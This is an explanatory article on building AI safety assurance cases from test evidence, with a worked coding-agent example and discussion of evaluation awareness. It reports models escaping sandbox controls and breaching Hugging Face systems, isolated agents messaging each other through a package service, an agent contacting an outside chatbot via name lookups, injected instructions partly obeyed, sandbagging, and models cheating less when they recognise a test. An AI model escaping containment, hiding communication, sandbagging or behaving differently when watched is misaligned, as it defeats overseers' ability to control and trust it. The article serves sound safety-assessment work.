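# Organising AI safety test evidence into assurance cases and dashboards

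## What is an assurance case, and where do test results sit in it?

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is acceptable safety. Operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms have written safety cases for decades. Since 2024, AI developers and government institutes have been adapting the method to frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose systems.

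An assurance case is a developer's written argument from test results to a conclusion about whether an AI system is safe enough for a particular use, set out so that other people can look for weak steps. The test results are its evidence. They usually come from separate tests that each measure something narrow, such as how often the model obeys harmful requests or how often an attacker can hijack it. The people approving a release have to judge the safety of the whole system, and they may see these results only as a row of coloured statuses on a dashboard, without the reasoning that connects them to that judgement.

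### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system that can be true or false. For example, "hostile instructions hidden in data succeed in at most 1% of attempts" is a claim, while "prompt injection" is only a topic. Claims can include numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in a short guide to the Assurance 2.0 method, give the example of a probability of failure on demand below 1 in 10,000. Evidence is a test result or other record, such as a design document, together with the reason it is relevant to a claim. The argument connects the evidence to the claims and the lower claims to the higher ones. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (SCSC, 2021), which the Safety-Critical Systems Club maintains for engineers who draw such arguments, defines an argument as "a connected series of claims intended to establish an overall claim".

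An assurance case is structured as a tree. In a case for a hypothetical coding agent, a language model that reads a company's code, edits files and runs commands, the top claim is that the agent is acceptably safe for the company's own programmers to use. Three claims support it: that the agent rarely obeys harmful requests, that hostile instructions hidden in its data rarely succeed, and that it rarely acts beyond its permissions. The argument linking them to the top claim is that they cover the ways the agent could do serious harm. Each of the three claims is supported by a test report and a further argument that the test cases resemble what the agent will encounter in use.

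Either argument can fail even when every test passes. If the agent could also do harm by unintentionally writing insecure code, the top claim is not fully supported, and more injection testing won't fix that. If the testers' attacks were much cruder than a real attacker's, the injection report is accurate but provides little support for the claim above it.

Engineers commonly draw the tree in one of two notations. One is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which was developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. In GSN, a rectangle represents a claim, called a goal. A parallelogram represents a strategy, which is the reasoning from lower goals to a higher one, and a circle represents a solution, which refers to an item of evidence. Other symbols record the context, the assumptions and the justification for a choice, and a hollow diamond marks a line of argument that the author has left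 undeveloped. Solid arrowheads show support and hollow ones show context. Loops are not allowed, so no claim can end up supporting itself.

The second notation, described in Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, has only the three kinds of node in its name. Adelard, the firm that developed the notation, allows an author to leave out the argument node where the approach is straightforward or the audience already understands it. AI authors have perhaps done this too often. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to a published AI case in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. Their objection is compatible with Adelard's rule, since the step from a model's test scores to the harm it could do is hardly ever straightforward.

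In GSN, test results sit in solutions, the circles at the foot of the tree. A solution must be a noun phrase, such as "Injection test report", because it makes no claim of its own. The author must therefore state what the report is supposed to establish in a goal, a rectangle above it, written as a full sentence that states a proposition. By drawing the arrow between them, the author asserts that the evidence suffices, and the reader may reject that assertion. SCSC states explicitly that GSN documents an argument without establishing its truth. The international standard for assurance cases, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, specifies terms and a top-level structure but places no requirement on the quality of the contents, according to the summary in iTeh's *Systems and software engineering* (2022).

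### Objectives, arguments, evidence and scope

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The tree contains the arguments and evidence. The objectives are what the tree has to prove, and the scope is where the proof holds.

Objectives are the safety requirements that the developer will argue it has met. They have to concern outcomes rather than processes, because a developer could truthfully say "We tested the system with state-of-the-art techniques" about a dangerous system. As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues treat a risk as unacceptable if the system has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The burden of proof is on the developer, so the reader presumes the system is unsafe until the arguments show otherwise.

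In their account, arguments are a hierarchy of claims that together imply the objectives, along with a statement of how confident the developer is in each claim. The illustration uses an inability argument, whose top claim is that the system cannot cause catastrophic harm even if it tries. Beneath that claim are capability limits that the system must not have crossed. The evidence includes the results, how the developer produced them and who verified them, so an evaluation report would come with its methods and the test script.

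The scope describes the system and the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who has access, which safeguards are running and how long the case remains valid. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, anyone with a free account can use the model, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff. The case allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it act). Once progress reaches that limit, the developer must write a new case. Buhl and colleagues offer the example as a sketch of the form and do not claim that such a case would be sound.

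A safety case also differs from a safety framework, which is a developer's policy for measuring and limiting risk across all its frontier systems. A safety case covers only one system. According to Buhl and colleagues, it must show that the system stays below the framework's thresholds and explain why a system below those thresholds is safe enough.

### From power presses to language models

Safety cases grew out of a change in British safety law. Older rules tended to prescribe specific precautions. In *Safety Cases*, Wilkinson (2002), an Australian offshore safety official, cites 1965 regulations under which nobody could use a power press after its tools were set until an appointed person had tested every safety device on it. A goal-setting rule states the required result and leaves the method open. The Factories Act 1961, for example, required secure fencing around dangerous machinery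 without saying how to provide it. Under goal-setting rules, somebody has to show that the chosen method achieves the result, and high-hazard industries used safety cases to do this.

The nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 required every nuclear plant to obtain a licence, and an adequate safety case is one of the standard licence conditions. Accidents then spread the practice to other industries. An explosion at Flixborough killed 28 people on the site in 1974, the Seveso disaster in Italy followed two years later, and by 1984 British regulations required manufacturers with major hazards to prepare written safety reports. These requirements did not cover the offshore oil industry when the Piper Alpha platform disaster killed 167 men in 1988. Lord Cullen's inquiry endorsed safety cases, and HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation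 (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) describes the regulations that put some of his principal recommendations into law. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), a review of six UK industries, dates the adoption of safety cases in defence to 1996. It also cites Cullen's view that a safety case should primarily assure the operators themselves, and only secondarily satisfy the regulator.

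The AI literature starts in 2024, when Joshua Clymer and three co-authors published a framework for justifying the safety of advanced AI systems. The paper by Buhl and colleagues followed later that year, and both papers cited the use of safety cases in other industries as a reason to try them. Also in 2024, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, began writing sketches, which set out the arguments and evidence that one particular safety method would need. It held that nobody could yet build a full case for models significantly more advanced than those of the time. A later post for the institute by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, still listed how to word the top claim and how to measure confidence among the unsolved problems.

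These AI cases rely more on test results than the older ones did. Feakins and colleagues note that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and a birdstrike test is one step among many. The AI cases they surveyed mostly argue that the developer looked for dangerous behaviour in the finished system and didn't find it. Feakins and colleagues consider that argument insufficient, and say it would be insufficient in any other safety-critical industry. The older approach may be hard to follow, though. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that engineers designed safety cases for deterministic systems with a specification, and that AI systems are fundamentally different. As long as developers have little other evidence, a mistake about what a test shows weakens an AI case more than it would an aircraft's.

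### Result, assessment and decision

One such mistake is to treat a test result as a judgement about a claim, or as a decision to deploy. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) keeps three separate records to prevent this. R-BED, short for Risk-Based Evaluability Design, is a proposed procedure for getting from test evidence to a deployment decision. The paper is a November 2026 preprint by one independent author, who states that no part of the procedure has been empirically validated. Keeping the records separate is good practice whether or not the rest of the procedure proves useful.

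The test result records the number of tries, the number of failures, the statistical interval around the failure rate, and the logs. The evidence assessment records the status of each claim (supported, refuted, unresolved or not applicable) and the reasons for it. The deployment decision records what a named person has authorised, under what conditions and until when.

Srivastava works through an invented customer-support agent that can issue refunds. In 3 of 20 trials, a hostile note among the documents the agent retrieved led it to attempt a refund above its limit, which refuted the claim that such a note cannot override refund policy. The developer then added an authorisation check on the server, out of the model's reach. None of 60 forced attempts got past it, which supported the claim that the server rejects such refunds under the tested conditions. Full deployment was still ruled out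 because there was no evidence from production-like use for a further claim, that no unauthorised refund is ever completed. The decision, which no single test result or claim status could have settled, was to run a pilot on 5% of support tickets for 30 days.

Different people often own the different records. In the process that Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and the decision-makers receive it last, although a regulator may act as both reviewer and decision-maker. If a tester reports the result "no successful attacks" and the board hears "safe against attacks", somebody has skipped the review, where the quality of the attacks could have been questioned.

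The reviewer should also ask exactly what the testers tested. Srivastava uses the term "configured system" for the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, safeguards and the setting it runs in. A deployment decision is about this whole system, and results for the model alone may not carry over once it can run commands on a company's servers.

### The coding agent's results

Suppose the developer of the coding agent has finished testing one configured system. It has grouped its claims under three risk dimensions (kinds of harm or failure), each of which requires a single claim. Before testing, it set the same threshold for all three, a failure rate of at most 1%. The figures are invented.

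| Risk dimension | Claim | Tests | Failures | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | The agent obeys at most 1% of harmful requests | 1,000 | 3 | 0.3% |
| Prompt injection | At most 1% of hostile instructions hidden in data succeed | 300 | 0 | 0% |
| Unauthorised actions | The agent exceeds its permissions in at most 1% of tasks | 100 | 0 | 0% |

A dimension counts as evidenced when every claim it requires is supported. Each dimension here requires one claim, about how often the agent would fail across all its future use. The developer has seen only 1,000 tries for one dimension, 300 for another and 100 for the third. All three observed failure rates are under the threshold, so a dashboard coloured from the last column would show every row green, with harmful requests closest to the threshold. But whether each dimension is evidenced depends on how precisely the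 developer can estimate the true failure rate from that many tries.

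## How is evidence grouped into risk dimensions and system components?

The coding agent's developer put its results in a table with one row per kind of harm. It could have sorted the same 1,400 tests by safeguard, stage of development, or the kind of argument they support. The grouping determines which gaps a reader can see. A table of harms doesn't show that nobody tested the monitor. A table of safeguards would, but it wouldn't show that nobody had thought of a particular harm.

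### By kind of harm

Frontier developers mostly start from harms when grouping evidence. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Areas that might cause severe harm but don't yet meet those criteria go into "research categories". These are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological risks. OpenAI deals with persuasion outside the framework, partly by investigating misuse of its products. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied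 the existing framework to its new model Astra on 1 September.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, groups risks differently from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The Code therefore puts nuclear and biological tests under the same heading, while OpenAI tracks biological risk and only researches nuclear risk. The Code also has a heading for manipulation tests, which the Preparedness Framework lacks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary for the Code, overlaps with the Preparedness Framework but doesn't replace it, so OpenAI has to sort evidence about the same model both ways.

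Grouping evidence by harm works poorly for a weakness that cuts across harms. Misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, could make almost any harm more likely. Yet the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cybersecurity is the only one of OpenAI's categories that triggers safeguards against misalignment. Evidence of misalignment has no category of its own, and a reader who looks only at the biology category will not find it.

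### By safeguard and stage

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* grouped the company's protections into four layers by what they do. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes them. Alignment training makes the model behave as intended. Sandboxing limits the files, tools and networks it can reach. Blocking safeguards classify requests and actions and stop the dangerous ones. Monitoring finds odd behaviour so that people can step in.

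OpenAI relies on different safety layers at different stages. During research, it depends mainly on sandboxing and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. In internal deployment, the model leaves the sandbox and can reach staff messages, source code and company infrastructure, so alignment, classifiers and monitoring matter more. In external deployment, OpenAI relies on alignment, classifiers and after-the-fact investigations. A sandbox test from the research stage is therefore weak evidence that the same model is safe when employees later use it.

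Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards gives the chance that they all fail only if they fail independently. For example, if one safeguard fails in 10% of cases and another in 20%, and their failures are independent, both fail in 2% of cases. Without evidence of independence, Srivastava allows for any joint failure rate between 0 and 10%.

An incident in July 2026 shows how two barriers can fail together. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another left messages on an internal service for fetching software packages. They reached the internet through the same service. A list of safeguards would have included agent separation and internet blocking as separate entries,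 without showing that both depended on one piece of software.

OpenAI's headings have also changed, so anyone comparing its evidence from August to November has to re-sort it first. In August, OpenAI described its safeguards under three principles: monitoring, alignment and security, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Guidelines that followed based safety cases on alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* noted that these guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, and not deployment. By November, blocking had become a separate layer.

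Stages can be as narrow as a single research job. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. These cases are probably modest, since OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had called full safety cases an aspiration six weeks earlier.

### By stage of development

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York that follows one machine-learning component from specification to installation. It has six stages: defining the component's role in the system's safety, setting its safety requirements, managing its data, training it, verifying it, and integrating it into the system. The developer builds part of the assurance argument at each stage. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues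 (2025) recommend AMLAS for models with a specific purpose, such as identifying pedestrians, and emphasise the need to justify the model's training data, test data and safety requirements.

This exposes some faults that wouldn't appear in a test report. If a pedestrian detector's training photographs contain few people in wheelchairs, the fault is in data management, and a good average score at verification doesn't fix it. The method fits the coding agent less well. A company that builds an agent on a bought language model usually can't inspect the training data, so it has nothing to put under two of the six stages. The supplier may also change the model without notice. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* raises this problem for third-party models in general.

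### By kind of argument

Evidence can also be sorted by the reason it gives for expecting no harm. A 2024 framework by Joshua Clymer and his co-authors includes arguments that the system is unable to cause the harm, that safeguards would stop it, and that the system is trustworthy enough not to cause it. Low scores on hacking tasks support the first argument, blocked attacks the second, and evidence about the model's aims the third.

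Sorting evidence this way shows which evidence will stop being useful as models improve. OpenAI reported that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. A safety case for Astra therefore can't argue that the model lacks dangerous cybersecurity capabilities. Evidence gathered to support that argument for an earlier model doesn't carry over, so the case has to rest on safeguards and trustworthiness.

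The trustworthiness argument needs evidence from several stages. In November 2026 Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, began a four-month assessment inside OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by thezvi, lists the assessment's four claims: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it in internal use, and any reasoning behind it would be detectable. The second and third claims depend on the fourth, because finding no subversion means little if the testers could not have recognised it.

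The categories depend on one another too. A low score on a hacking test is evidence that the model can't hack only if the model was trying. If it was sandbagging, that is evidence against its trustworthiness. A reader who sees the result filed under "unable" may not realise that this classification depends on the model having tried.

### Three fuller schemes

The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument combines several of these groupings in one structure. Balanced means that the case weighs safety against other values, such as fairness and human autonomy, in discussion with the people affected. Integrated means that technical claims connect to clinical, social or engineering ones. Habli and colleagues use the example of a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, which must not recommend a drug that raises blood pressure to a patient whose pressure is already high. This clinical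 claim depends on the technical claim that training penalised the model for such recommendations. Grounded means that familiar safety practice, such as deriving requirements from hazards, still applies.

The argument has four parts. An ethics argument handles the trade-offs, and a system safety argument covers hazards and controls in the wider system. An argument for purpose-built models follows AMLAS, and an argument for general-purpose models covers risky capabilities and guardrails. The coding agent's 1,000 harmful requests would go into the general-purpose model argument, and its permission checks would go into the system safety argument. The system safety argument also requires evidence about monitoring, so the developer would discover that this evidence is missing.

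Habli and colleagues separate the model from the system because they think the frontier literature tends to conflate the two. Information a model provides about biological weapons can lead to an attack only if someone has the intent and resources to use it. A claim about the model's danger is therefore partly a claim about the society around it, and a capability score is only part of the evidence for that claim.

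*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* classifies the parts of the safety case instead. It has three types of claim (assertion-based, constraint-based and capability-based) and five types of argument (demonstrative, comparative, causal or explanatory, risk-based, and normative). Its seven families of evidence are empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert-driven, formal methods, operational or field data, and model-based. The types overlap on purpose. For example, a test that compares the agent with human programmers provides both empirical and comparative evidence.

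This classification shows that the coding agent's three results are all empirical tests. There are no field data, no expert review and no formal proof that the permission check works, so a mistake common to the developer's tests could undermine the whole case. The classification does not sort evidence by harm, so a case could include all seven families of evidence and still contain nothing about insecure code.

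Srivastava's R-BED procedure has thirteen dimensions in three groups. A dimension here is any category for a claim and its evidence, not necessarily a kind of harm.

| Group | Dimensions | What the evidence is about |
|---|---|---|
| Technical failure | Data foundations, system design, predictive validity, fairness, failure analysis, explainability | Where, when and for whom the system fails |
| Deployment controls | AI authority, human mediation, exposure control, harm detection | Whether mechanisms outside the model's judgement limit or catch a failure |
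| Consequence and impact | Incremental impact, scale, regulatory and reputational impact | How much extra harm follows, and how widely |

Evidence in one group cannot substitute for evidence in another, and R-BED never adds the dimensions into a score. The reason is easiest to see in the formula for the expected loss from one kind of failure:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of that harm

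Each factor needs its own evidence. Tests under realistic conditions estimate how often the system fails. To learn whether a failure leads to harm, testers have to force failures and check whether the controls contain them. Assessing severity requires evidence about consequences, such as what a stolen password would let an attacker do. The three groups correspond only roughly to the three factors, since a control can also reduce severity. The formula also leaves out both misuse and the harm caused by behaviour that meets every claim, which Srivastava treats separately.

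The coding agent's developer has no evidence in the third group. It hasn't asked how much damage a successful injection could do or how many of the company's projects it could reach. More tests of the first kind would not show either, even if the results were clean.

### The coding agent as a grid

A grid with risk dimensions as rows and system components as columns combines two of these groupings. To fill it in, the developer must know which component produced each result. The totals in the original table don't show that, so the developer might go back to the logs to find out.

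In 288 of the 300 injection tests, the model ignored the hidden instruction. In the other 12, it tried to obey by issuing a command outside its permissions, and the permission check blocked it every time. In the 100 ordinary tasks, the model never attempted a forbidden command. The monitor is a separate program that reads the agent's actions and alerts staff. No test report recorded whether the monitor raised an alert.

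| Risk dimension | Model | Tool permissions | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Obeyed 3 of 1,000 | Not applicable | No evidence |
| Prompt injection | Followed 12 of 300 | Refused 12 of 12 | No evidence |
| Unauthorised actions | Attempted none in 100 tasks | Refused the same 12 of 12 | No evidence |

The prompt injection row now shows that the model followed 4% of the 300 hostile instructions, above the 1% threshold set for the whole agent. None of the instructions succeeded, because the permission check stopped the ones the model followed. If the company later widens the agent's permissions to save its programmers time, the 0-in-300 result will no longer describe the agent they are using.

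The monitor column is empty. R-BED credits a control only when there is evidence that it works, so a safety case that relies on staff to catch whatever the permissions miss has an unsupported step. The column can stay empty if the case doesn't rely on the monitor and the developer states this. The developer should also distinguish "not applicable" from "no evidence". For example, tool permissions can't stop a programmer's request for malicious code, because fulfilling it needs only the file access that the agent has for ordinary work. The developer should write this reason down so that readers can tell a cell that needs no test from one that somebody forgot.

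The 12 refusals correctly appear in two cells. They are relevant to prompt injection because they show that the permission check stopped injected commands, and to unauthorised actions because they show that it stopped commands outside the agent's permissions. Srivastava expects a single record of an agent's steps to inform several parts of a case in this way.

Treating the two appearances as separate evidence counts the same tests twice. The unauthorised actions row has only 100 tests, the fewest of the three. The agent also stayed within its permissions in all 300 injection tests, so a hurried analyst might add them to that row and report no failures in 400 tests. The rows would then total 1,700 tests, although the developer ran 1,400.

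The total of 400 is also misleading because the claim was about ordinary tasks, and injection tests aren't ordinary tasks. The 300 injection tests also share weaknesses. If the attacks were crude, the evidence in the injection row and most of the evidence in the enlarged row would be weak, though a reader would take the rows for two independent results. The model also attempted 12 forbidden commands during those tests, and the enlarged row omits them if the analyst copies over only the clean outcomes.

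R-BED has a rule against counting the same loss twice. When a regulatory penalty already appears in an estimate of direct losses, the author records the amount once and refers to it from the other dimension. The developer can do the same for tests by giving each test run one identifier, letting any cell cite it, and counting distinct runs when reporting a total. Readers can then see when a result is shared, though this doesn't settle how much that result should support each claim.

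### Is the list of dimensions complete?

A grid with every cell filled may still have the wrong rows or columns. The coding agent's case relies on its three dimensions covering the ways the agent could do serious harm, and that claim needs evidence too.

Traditional safety engineering gets that evidence from methodical searches that reviewers can repeat. In a fault tree analysis, engineers start from an accident and work backwards through the combinations of faults that could cause it. In a failure mode and effects analysis, they start from each part, list the ways it can fail and work forwards to the effects. They then argue in the assurance case that competent people searched a well-understood design in both directions and that every hazard they found has a row.

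Another approach is to divide harms into categories that cover every possible case. Srivastava separates harm that follows from a failure, harm from misuse, and harm from behaviour that meets every claim. Applying this division to the coding agent reveals two missing rows. Harmful requests are misuse and unauthorised actions are failures, but insecure code is also a failure and has no row. There is also no row for harm from correct behaviour, such as deleting an old database on request when another team was still using it. However, a division broad enough to include everything gives little guidance on what to test. "Failure" covers an unlimited number of behaviours, and someone still has to identify the important ones.

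Borrowing a published list of risks is quicker than writing one, but the developer also inherits the rules used to select those risks. OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk include that it be measurable. This makes sense for deciding where to prepare first, but it can make a safety case circular. The developer has evidence for every listed risk partly because risks without good tests were excluded. OpenAI reduces the problem by publishing research categories for risks that do not meet its tracking criteria. Its first framework, in 2023, also set up a workstream for "unknown unknowns", meaning risks that nobody had yet identified. Under the EU Code, developers should likewise look for systemic risks beyond the four it names.

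For general-purpose systems, all of these arguments are weaker. Engineers can list nearly all the ways a pedestrian detector can fail, such as missing a person, reporting one who isn't there, or putting one in the wrong place, but a language model has no comparable specification. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* explains that developers discover its capabilities after training, and that behaviours such as prompt injection emerge only under testing that resembles deployment. Its behaviour also changes with prompts and fine-tuning. Because examining the design can't reveal some hazards, the developer has to argue from how hard people looked for them. That argument is much weaker, especially when the same team chose the tests.

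The columns can be incomplete too. In the July incident, the models got out through a service for fetching software packages, and a grid with columns for the model, the sandbox and the monitor would have had no column for that service. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend attacking every service a model could touch during training, according to The Indian Express. That month, an agent in training had found another route, sending questions to an outside chatbot through the system that translates internet names into addresses. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes, 日本時事新聞 reports, but stopping the job took two and a half hours.

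The coding agent's developer has a reason to test the monitor first, because it is the only one of the three components that might detect a harm that has no row. The test should include some behaviour that the monitor's builders did not have in mind, such as the agent writing insecure code.

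## What makes a test result support a claim?

A test result supports a claim when the result would be unlikely if the claim were false. Zero successes from crude injection attacks would be poor evidence that an agent resists prompt injection, because a vulnerable agent would have stopped them too. The value of a score therefore depends on the reasoning that connects it to the claim.

### From "no unacceptable cyber risk" to a test score

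*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out that reasoning for an inability argument, in which a developer argues that its model can't enable serious cyberattacks even without safeguards. Developers of models weaker than Astra can still use the template, and safety cases that rely on safeguards need many of the same steps.

The top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues don't put a number on the risk because they think nobody can yet derive one reliably from test scores. They divide the claim into conventional attacks, which resemble known ones, and novel attacks, which don't. This covers every attack by definition, but developers can't write tests for attacks that nobody has imagined. For those, the template relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the case, and an emergency plan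 for taking the model offline. These measures fail if harm comes faster than the monitoring can detect it, or if the developer is unwilling to withdraw a profitable product. A developer also can't withdraw a model it has published for anyone to download.

For conventional attacks, the developer lists "risk models", each with a threat actor, a type of attack and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the AI to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the AI can't raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next threat actor up. The developer must test the AI on at least the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that an AI too weak for those is also too weak for the harder ones.

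This step fails if an attack is missing from the list. Some attack methods are secret for national security reasons, so Goemans and colleagues suggest working with government cybersecurity authorities. The reasoning from easy attacks to hard ones can also fail if the AI's abilities are uneven. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reports that performance varies greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area isn't enough to judge how much the AI would help in another. For example, an AI might be bad at finding flaws in code but good at writing emails that trick people into revealing their passwords.

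Testers can't attack a real power grid, so they use proxy tasks. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the AI must find a string of text hidden in a target computer system. One set tests whether the AI can find vulnerabilities, and another tests whether it can exploit them. To set the threshold, the developer needs to know how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same tasks without AI.

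Results on a proxy task are weak evidence about real attacks if the task doesn't represent them well. The testers may have chosen tasks that the AI does badly on, perhaps because their company wants to release it. Volunteers may not try as hard as real attackers, which would distort the human scores used to set the threshold. A skilled attacker could also achieve more by building an automated agent around the AI than by chatting with it, so a test that covers only chatting would miss this danger.

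The last step is to infer from a low score that the AI lacks the ability, and this inference is unsound if elicitation was weak. Elicitation means drawing out what the AI can do with better prompts, software tools and fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). Where the threat comes from the most sophisticated attackers, Goemans and colleagues want testers to continue elicitation until further effort brings little improvement, and they want independent reviewers to read the records. Even then, a hostile state might have better training data, such as a private database of vulnerabilities. The developer can allow for this by setting the threshold well below the level of ability that would be dangerous.

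The AI might also be sandbagging, which means deliberately scoring lower than it could, to improve its chances of deployment or reduce the monitoring it faces. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report treats sandbagging as a possibility that evaluators must consider.

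### How much is a pass worth?

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, give a general test for this kind of weakness. Evidence has to discriminate between a claim and its counterclaim (that the claim is false). They illustrate this with a test oracle, the means by which engineers judge whether each test outcome is correct. Suppose the engineers validated the oracle thoroughly on the previous version of a system, but the requirements have since changed. An oracle that misjudges the new requirements could have done equally well on the old version, so without further information, the validation is no evidence that the oracle is sound for the new requirements.

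The usual measure of discrimination is the likelihood ratio. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a pass on the odds that a system is safe:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass, if safe) / P(pass, if unsafe)

Suppose a reviewer thinks a system is as likely to be safe as unsafe, so the odds that it is safe are 1 to 1. Suppose also that a safe system would pass the test 99% of the time and an unsafe one 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.99 / 0.60 = 1.65. After a pass, the odds that the system is safe are 1.65 to 1, which is a probability of 1.65 / 2.65, or about 62%.

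Now suppose the unsafe system can recognise the test and behave well during it, so that it passes 90% of the time. The ratio falls to 1.1, and a pass raises the reviewer's belief to only about 52%.

| How often an unsafe system passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Belief in safety after a pass | Belief in safety after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.65 | 62% | 2% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 52% | 9% |

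The last column shows that a failure is still strong evidence in both cases, because a safe system fails only 1% of the time. A test can therefore be good at exposing an unsafe system and almost useless for showing that a system is safe. Repeating the test won't necessarily help, since an unsafe system that recognised it the first time will probably recognise it again.

Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against using exact numbers here, because the probabilities are human judgements. They think "low", "medium" and "high" are usually enough. Even rough answers help reviewers look for two kinds of defeater. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak or not properly connected to the claim, for example because the injection attacks were crude. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a successful attack.

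The hardest probability to judge is how often an unsafe system would pass the test. A developer can get some idea by running the test on a system deliberately made unsafe. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Hua and colleagues built something similar, a model trained to behave differently when it recognised a test. They could make it behave in the test as it did with real users by adjusting its internal activity. But a model deliberately trained to behave this way may not resemble one that developed the behaviour by itself.

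### Do models recognise tests?

Current models can often tell a test from real use when someone asks them to. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to classify such records. They measured success by AUROC, roughly the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

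Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

How often models mention being tested without being asked depends on the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen in which six models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested. They did so in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of comparable real sessions. In a different test, described in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), the rate stayed below 5% for 11 of 15 models. Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity could distinguish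 test prompts from real ones in all six models studied.

When a model recognises that it is being tested, the weight of the result changes only if the model also behaves differently. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. The evidence on whether models act on this recognition is mixed.

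Some evidence suggests that models behave better when told they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) put Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is general, a low cheating rate in an obvious test is weak evidence of a low rate in ordinary use.

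Hsu and Arnesen found the opposite when they compared results from a test of whether models respect warnings with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. A model's belief about the purpose of the test mattered most. Models succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in 22.8% of runs where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning itself for an attack. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match the test cases to real ones only approximately.

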